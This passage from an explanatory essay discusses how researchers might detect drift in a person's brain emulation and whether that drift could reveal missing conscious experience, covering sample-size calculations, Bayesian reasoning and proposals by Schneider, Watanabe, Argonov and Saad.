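The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size (80% power). One group of items tests how often the woman agrees with her own earlier answers, and the other tests how often the emulation agrees with them. For agreement rates of 80% and 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 items per group.

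| Rates to tell apart | Items needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | About 290 |
| 80% and 75% | About 1,090 |
| 80% and 78% | About 6,500 |
| 55% and 52% | About 4,300 |

The last row is for the earlier example of the sister's jokes. She would need about 4,300 jokes from each period. At ten a day, telling them to the emulation would take 14 months, and she would need equally good records from the woman's lifetime.

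The laboratory can get by with fewer questions if it asks the woman and the emulation the same ones. Suppose that on 15% of the questions the woman repeated her earlier answer but the emulation did not give it, and that on 5% the emulation gave it but she did not. Their rates could still be 80% and 70%, but about 155 questions would be enough, because comparing the two on each question removes some of the variation.

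The laboratory would also need more items if some of them were related. Ten questions about the same holiday are not independent, since someone who has forgotten the holiday will miss most of them. If the 290 items came in groups of ten like this, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the laboratory would need 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8 times as many, or about 810.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If the laboratory ran a separate test every month for a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. It could divide the 5% risk among the 12 tests, but it would then need around 510 items in each group every month to tell 80% from 70%. Planning a single analysis of the trend over the whole year would probably be better.

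A test can also miss a real difference. With 290 items in each group, the laboratory would detect a fall from 80% to 78% only about 9% of the time. It should therefore decide before the test how large a change would matter, and report afterwards how large a change the test could have missed.

### No original to follow

The woman's records stop at her death, so the laboratory can find out whether the emulation has changed since its first day, but nobody can check how she would have changed over the same ten years. A scan that left her alive would help, because researchers could keep testing her. Even then, she and the emulation would have different experiences, which would cause some of the differences between them.

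Researchers can study substitutes for the missing original, beginning with animals. They can record from an animal before scanning its brain, and follow its littermates afterwards. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, that combines brain-wide activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. Researchers could build a model from the wiring and part of the recordings, then test whether it predicts the rest. That would test how well the model matches the fish during the recorded period, but not whether it drifts later, because the recordings end when the scanning begins.

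Mice would allow a better test. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. If anyone succeeds, researchers could teach a litter of mice to run a maze, choose some at random for scanning, and test the emulations and the remaining mice a month later. If the living mice still knew the maze and the emulations had forgotten it, the emulations would probably have drifted. The experiment would reveal little about whether an emulated person's sense of humour or political opinions would drift.

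Another substitute is a group of living people who match a group of emulated people in age, health, education and so on. Researchers would need about 63 people in each group to detect an average difference of half a standard deviation on a memory test, and about 390 in each to detect a fifth of a standard deviation. The comparison could show that emulations tend to lose new memories faster than living people do, but not whether this particular woman would have become more forgetful anyway. The effect of learning that one is an emulation would still complicate the results.

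The laboratory could also run two emulations of the woman from the same scan, one with point neurons and one with ion channels and neurotransmitters. Both would have her memories and learn that they were emulations, so the shock of learning this would be less likely to explain a difference between them. Linssen and Koene recommend such comparisons for choices like the length of the time step, because the laboratory can easily rerun the model with other settings. If the coarser emulation stopped listening to music after two months in most of its runs and the finer one did not, the added detail probably caused the difference.

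The finer emulation is not necessarily more accurate, though, because the engineers would have had to guess more of its parameters. If both emulations left out a process that mattered, they could match each other for decades while drifting away from what the woman would have been.

| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Whether emulations keep particular skills and memories as long as living animals do | Whether the result applies to people |
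| Matched groups of people | Changes that are common among emulated people | How one individual would have changed |
| Emulations of one brain at different levels of detail | Whether an added process affects later behaviour | Errors and omissions that all the versions share |

If mouse emulations remembered the maze for a month only when they included a rule for protein synthesis, the laboratory's engineers would have good reason to add that rule to the woman's emulation. They could then run her emulation with and without the rule, and see whether only the version without it forgot her sister's visits.

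## Could a test show that missing experience caused the drift?

Suppose the protein rule works, and the woman's emulation now remembers her sister's visits for months but has stopped playing records. The sister thinks music no longer feels like anything to it. An engineer thinks the model's dopamine neurons respond too weakly. If the engineer corrects them and nothing changes, she can blame something else, because the emulation leaves out many processes and nobody knows what all of them do. The problem of attribution is that anyone can explain any drift as an ordinary modelling error.

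### What drift is worth as evidence

Two hypotheses could explain the drift. The first is that the emulation has only ordinary gaps, such as a missing chemical or a wrong parameter. The second is that it has the same gaps and also lacks an experience whose effects nothing in the model reproduces.

Suppose ordinary gaps alone would cause noticeable drift within ten years with a probability of 0.9. If the missing experience would separately cause drift half the time, the probability of drift on the second hypothesis is

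1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95

As with the emulation's reports, we multiply the odds of missing experience by the ratio of the two probabilities. For drift, the ratio is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so seeing drift barely changes the odds.

A more selective pattern could be much stronger evidence. Suppose the emulation works, talks and remembers much as the woman did, but gives up the things she did only for the feeling, such as listening to music, taking hot baths and eating chocolate. If the probability of this pattern is 0.05 given ordinary gaps and 0.5 given missing experience, the pattern favours missing experience over ordinary gaps by a factor of ten. The last column of the table assumes a 10% prior probability of missing experience.

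| Result | Probability with ordinary gaps only | Probability with missing experience too | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of any kind | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| No drift | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Selective loss of pleasures | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 | 53% |

Ten years without drift would be stronger evidence than drift, because it would halve the odds that the emulation leaves out something experience does. But it would not count against views on which an emulation could feel nothing without ever behaving differently.

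These numbers are invented, and the tenfold ratio depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that ordinary gaps would produce the same selective pattern. A weak dopamine signal could produce it, for example. If the engineers reviewed the known faults and concluded that ordinary gaps would produce the pattern 30% of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.7, and the 10% would rise only to 16%.

The probability of 0.5 is fair only if somebody predicted this pattern in advance. People who think experience helps us use information flexibly would have expected trouble with new situations instead. If people who think experience is missing would have counted any of ten patterns equally as support, each pattern had a probability of at most 0.1, and seeing one of them favours their hypothesis by a factor of at most two.

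### Putting a process back

The laboratory can test the engineer's explanation with a restoration experiment, in which it adds the suspected process and sees whether the drift stops. It starts three groups of copies from a state saved before the drift began. The first group runs the old model. The second has a stronger dopamine response to music. The third has an equally large dopamine response unrelated to music, to check whether any extra dopamine would make the emulation more active. If only the second group keeps playing records, the laboratory removes the stronger response and checks whether the habit fades.

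Researchers should set the strength of the new dopamine response from measurements of living listeners. If they instead adjust it until the emulation plays as many records as the woman did, the habit may return even if weak dopamine did not cause the drift.

Suppose the experiment succeeds and the laboratory finds a mechanism that keeps the emulation listening to music. The sister may still ask whether the emulation enjoys the music again, and people with three different views could accept the result but respond to her differently. A functionalist could say yes, if the mechanism completes the causal role that defines enjoyment. A supporter of integrated information theory would say that the hardware's structure has hardly changed, so its experience has hardly changed either. An epiphenomenalist would say that enjoyment never causes anyone to keep listening.

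To call the mechanism "enjoyment", we would need a theory of which processes are experiences, and there is no agreed theory. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* points out that researchers don't agree on the minimum that would be sufficient for consciousness.

Success would still count against the claim that nothing could replace what the woman's enjoyment contributed to her listening. The added process is only a calculation on a chip, so a program would have had the same effect.

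If the experiment fails, how strongly that points to missing experience depends on how much biologists know. Suppose that, after seeing the selective pattern, someone thinks there is a 53% chance that missing experience caused the drift, and the engineers then try every process on the biologists' list without success. Suppose also that the chance of something on the list working was 80% if ordinary gaps were to blame and 10% if missing experience was. The failure then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and the 53% becomes 83%. But if the list is poor, with only a 30% chance of containing the ordinary fault, the 53% becomes just 59%.

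The engineers would also have to try combinations, since two processes may work only together. Ten candidates make 1,023 combinations, including each candidate on its own.

Nobody has run such an experiment on a person's emulation. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe made the closest proposal for living brains in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (2014). He divides neural activity into its average over time and the fluctuations around that average. He hypothesizes that the average supplies the content of consciousness and that the fluctuations are consciousness itself.

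To test this, surgeons would cut the connections between an animal's two hemispheres and install an artificial link that can filter out the fluctuations. The animal would have to match something on its left with something on its right. If it succeeded with the filter off and failed with it on, Watanabe would count that as strong support for his hypothesis.

This would be good evidence that the fluctuations carry something the animal needs for the task. But that something could be ordinary information, such as the exact timing of spikes, which a filter that passes only averages would destroy. Watanabe himself calls the claim that the fluctuations are consciousness a "metaphysical assumption".

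### The chip test

Other researchers have proposed tests aimed at experience itself. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016) imagines a patient in 2045 who stays awake while surgeons replace a part of the brain that supports some kind of experience, such as vision, with a microchip. The patient then reports whether anything is missing, perhaps part of the visual field. This resembles Chalmers's fading qualia thought experiment, but Schneider wants a test that people could perform, and she doesn't assume that the chip duplicates the tissue perfectly.

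A reported loss would be a bad sign for the chip, though the cause might be poor engineering. Schneider would start to blame the material only after years of failed attempts. In *Artificial You*, she imagines ten years of failure with chips of every kind and says she would count that as strong evidence that machines built from those materials are not conscious.

If the patient notices no loss, Schneider concludes that the material can support experience in the right surroundings, but a particular machine made from it might still have the wrong organisation. She also insists that the implant use the same material and design as the machine being tested. Surgeons would have to implant the kind of processor the woman's emulation runs on to learn about that emulation.

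Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test has an "audience problem". If surgeons continue until the whole brain is silicon, the patient may still say, "I'm still conscious." People who doubt this report have no good reason to believe the same patient one or ten chips earlier, while those who believe it don't need the test.

Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate the problem with a simplified model of introspection. In this model, one part of the brain determines what the patient is experiencing by sending a query to other regions and interpreting the signals they return. Surgeons replace a region that normally supports the feeling of thirst with a chip. If the chip processes information as the region did, it returns the same signal, and the patient sincerely concludes, "I'm still feeling thirsty." The patient would conclude this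 whether or not the chip supported any feeling of thirst.

Schneider had considered chips that fool the patient, but she thought that building one would take a deliberate, expensive effort that people would know about. In Udell and Schwitzgebel's example, the engineers only try to copy the signals well, as the woman's laboratory did, and nobody intends to deceive the patient.

Schneider could reply that early in the procedure the patient is nearly all living tissue and should notice a change. Udell and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume that the loss would come early or be of a kind people can detect. They add that gradual changes can be easier to miss.

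The audience problem is serious for both possible reports. A patient can say that half the room has vanished only if the rest of the brain receives different signals or processes them differently, so a reported loss usually means that the chip isn't doing everything the tissue did. A report of no loss means that the chip does enough of it to keep the report the same. Neither report lets us separate the effect of the material from the effect of the signals. If a patient kept the implant for years and gradually lost interest in music, we would face the attribution problem again.

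A reported loss doesn't even show that the chip feels nothing. A commenter on Schneider's post pointed out that the chip might have an experience of its own that the patient doesn't share.

Udell and Schwitzgebel still think the test could be useful to some people. Supporters of integrated information theory, for example, might use gradual replacement to check whether the chips preserve the brain's internal loops, which would be hard to tell from a finished upload's behaviour.

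### Joining half a machine to half a brain

Watanabe also proposes connecting a machine to a living brain and finding out what the person sees. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field. In the 1960s Roger Sperry studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the hemispheres, and concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness. Watanabe wants to replace one of a volunteer's hemispheres with an artificial one and ask whether the two halves of the view still form a whole.

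According to his laboratory's page at the University of Tokyo, surgeons would cut the three bundles of fibres that join the hemispheres and insert a sheet of electrodes coated with living tissue, so that the cut fibres could grow onto it. The device would be a network of spiking neurons wired from a connectome, much like the woman's emulation. Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* describes the work as still theoretical, but Watanabe (2024), in *Creating Conscious Machines*, continues to defend the method as "seeing for ourselves".

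If the volunteer sees a unified view, Watanabe concludes that the device is conscious. This conclusion assumes that the two hemispheres of an ordinary brain work as a "master-master" system, with visual consciousness in both, as the abstract of his lecture in OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020) explains.

Even if that assumption is true, correct reports from the volunteer may not show that the device is conscious. Suppose the device is shown a red or a green apple, and the volunteer, who speaks with the living hemisphere, names the colour correctly every time. If the signals reaching the living hemisphere differ between the two apples, they may be enough to explain the answer, and an unconscious device could have sent them. If the signals don't differ, the living hemisphere has nothing physical to base its answer on.

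Watanabe expects the second outcome. He thinks that if the device is conscious, researchers could find two objects that the volunteer can tell apart by experience but not by what passes through the interface. He describes this as "clearly violating the law of physics", and he suspects that something similar happens in ordinary brains.

A result like that would be strong evidence for an influence missing from current physics. Researchers would first have to exclude hidden signals, such as a small eye movement that the device triggers and the living hemisphere notices. Watanabe's fluctuations might be a hidden signal too. If they let the volunteer reliably tell red from green, they carry information, whether or not anyone can decode it. Watanabe says they carry none in the normal sense, because nobody could decode them.

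If the device's half of the view is missing, the interface may be faulty, or the device may have no experience. The device might also have a stream of consciousness that never joined the volunteer's, as Sperry thought happened in his patients.

Sperry's interpretation is in doubt. *Split brain* (2017) describes extensive tests on two patients whose corpus callosum, the largest of the three bundles, had been completely cut. The patients couldn't compare things across the two halves of the visual field, but the study concludes that their consciousness was undivided. If that is right, researchers can't assume that each hemisphere has its own consciousness, so a unified view would be weaker evidence of experience in the device.

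### Reports the emulation inherited

The laboratory's easiest option is to ask the emulation what it feels, but the answer may not show whether it feels anything. The emulation was copied from the brain of a woman who had talked about feelings for decades, and it inherited her way of talking about them. It also remembers describing a toothache to a dentist and watching films about ghosts.

Argonov (2014), in *Experimental Methods for Unraveling the Mind–Body Problem*, lists five possible sources of talk about consciousness. A speaker may be describing real features of their own brain, making a cognitive error, drawing on innate knowledge, or saying what they learned to say from conversations and books. Alternatively, something non-physical may be acting on their body. The emulation remembers the woman's lifetime of conversations and books, so we can't infer any of the other sources from its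 talk.

For the same reason, another test, which Schneider designed with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, wouldn't work on the emulation. They would ask an AI system about ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies, on the theory that only a conscious being would easily understand them. The test works only if the system hasn't already learned about consciousness from people.

Argonov suggests a way to remove most of the inheritance. Researchers would simulate a human being from the embryo onwards, and the simulated child would control a robot, learn a language and talk to people who avoided philosophy. If the child grew up to talk about experience as other people do, perhaps wondering whether someone else's red looks like its own blue, Argonov thinks this would refute interactionism, because nothing non-physical can influence a deterministic computer's calculations without causing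 obvious errors. If the child never talked this way, that would prove nothing, because the model might be faulty.

An interactionist could answer that the researchers had already included the influence of experience when they fitted the model. That answer would be less convincing if they had built the model from basic chemistry and physics alone.

Even a positive result wouldn't show that the simulated child felt anything. Argonov allows that people may be born with some knowledge of consciousness, and an accurate simulation would be born with it too. Similarly, he says that the talk of other simulated creatures could show that the real creature is conscious without showing that the computer is.

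The woman's emulation might instead say that something is missing. This would be more surprising than "I feel fine" and would suggest that something in the model had changed. But people with depression often say that food and music have lost their appeal, and we don't conclude that they feel nothing. The emulation could have a faulty reward signal. Or the woman may have believed that machines can't feel, and her emulation may be applying that belief to itself.

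The engineers can at least find out where a report comes from. If the emulation still says "that hurts" after they silence the model neurons that respond to injury, it is probably repeating a habit. If its words closely follow the activity of those neurons, it is describing its present state. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) recommends combining evidence about behaviour and internal structure in this way, because neither is enough alone. Even together, they would not show whether the state that the emulation describes feels like anything.

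### Does experience require biology?

Perhaps neuroscientists could settle this by finding a biological process that occurs in people whenever they are conscious and never when they aren't. If the emulation's hardware lacked that process, we might conclude that it had no experience.

*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) explains why even a perfect match of this kind wouldn't be enough. The process has a function in the brain, and experience may match that function just as well as it matches the process. A machine might perform the same function without living cells. Some non-biological states that no human can have may also produce experience.

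Saad suggests judging such evidence by how it bears on what he calls the biological requirement, the claim that, given the laws of nature, nothing can have an experience without having a biological state. This claim doesn't imply that biological states are sufficient for experience. It is also true on hybrid views, where experience depends on a biological state together with something else, and on "tethered" views, where experience depends on a function that only living tissue can perform.

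The restoration experiment provides little evidence about the biological requirement. The engineers repaired the dopamine response without putting any dopamine into the computer. If the records came back, the repair would show that living tissue isn't needed for that behaviour, but enjoyment might still need it. If every repair failed, tethered views would gain a little support, since only living tissue might be able to perform the missing function.

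Evidence for a close link between experience and biology can make a conscious emulation more likely. Saad imagines, for example, that experience turns out to require a certain kind of recurrent processing that only brains and AI systems that emulate brains have. Evidence against a close link could also make machine consciousness less likely, if experience turned out to depend on a kind of integration that doesn't require biology but that AI systems necessarily lack.

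### What each result would count against

The table lists three possible results of a long study of the woman's emulation. "Known biology" means processes biologists have already identified. The selective drift is the loss of pleasures in the Bayesian example. In the first column, we assume the study was large enough to detect any drift that mattered.

| View | No drift | Drift that known biology repairs | Selective drift that resists repair |
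|---|---|---|---|
| Experience is a physical process | Not evidence against it. The model may reproduce the effects of the process. | Not evidence against it. The repair may have supplied those effects. | Not evidence against it. Biologists may not have found the process yet. |
| Experience is a functional role | Not evidence against it. | Not evidence against it. The first model was too coarse. | Not evidence against it, but perhaps against the hope that a computer can fill the role. |
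| Epiphenomenalism | Not evidence against it. | Not evidence against it. | Weak evidence against it. Its supporters must blame an unknown physical fault. |
| Interactionist dualism | Evidence against it, unless fitting reproduced the influence of experience. | Weak evidence against it, because a physical process explains the drift. | Evidence for it, though an unknown physical fault could explain the drift too. |
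| Russellian monism | Not evidence against it. | Not evidence against it. | Weak evidence against versions on which physics is complete. |
| The biological requirement | Not evidence against it. The emulation may feel nothing. | Not evidence against it. The repair restored only behaviour. | Not evidence against it, and weak support for tethered views. |
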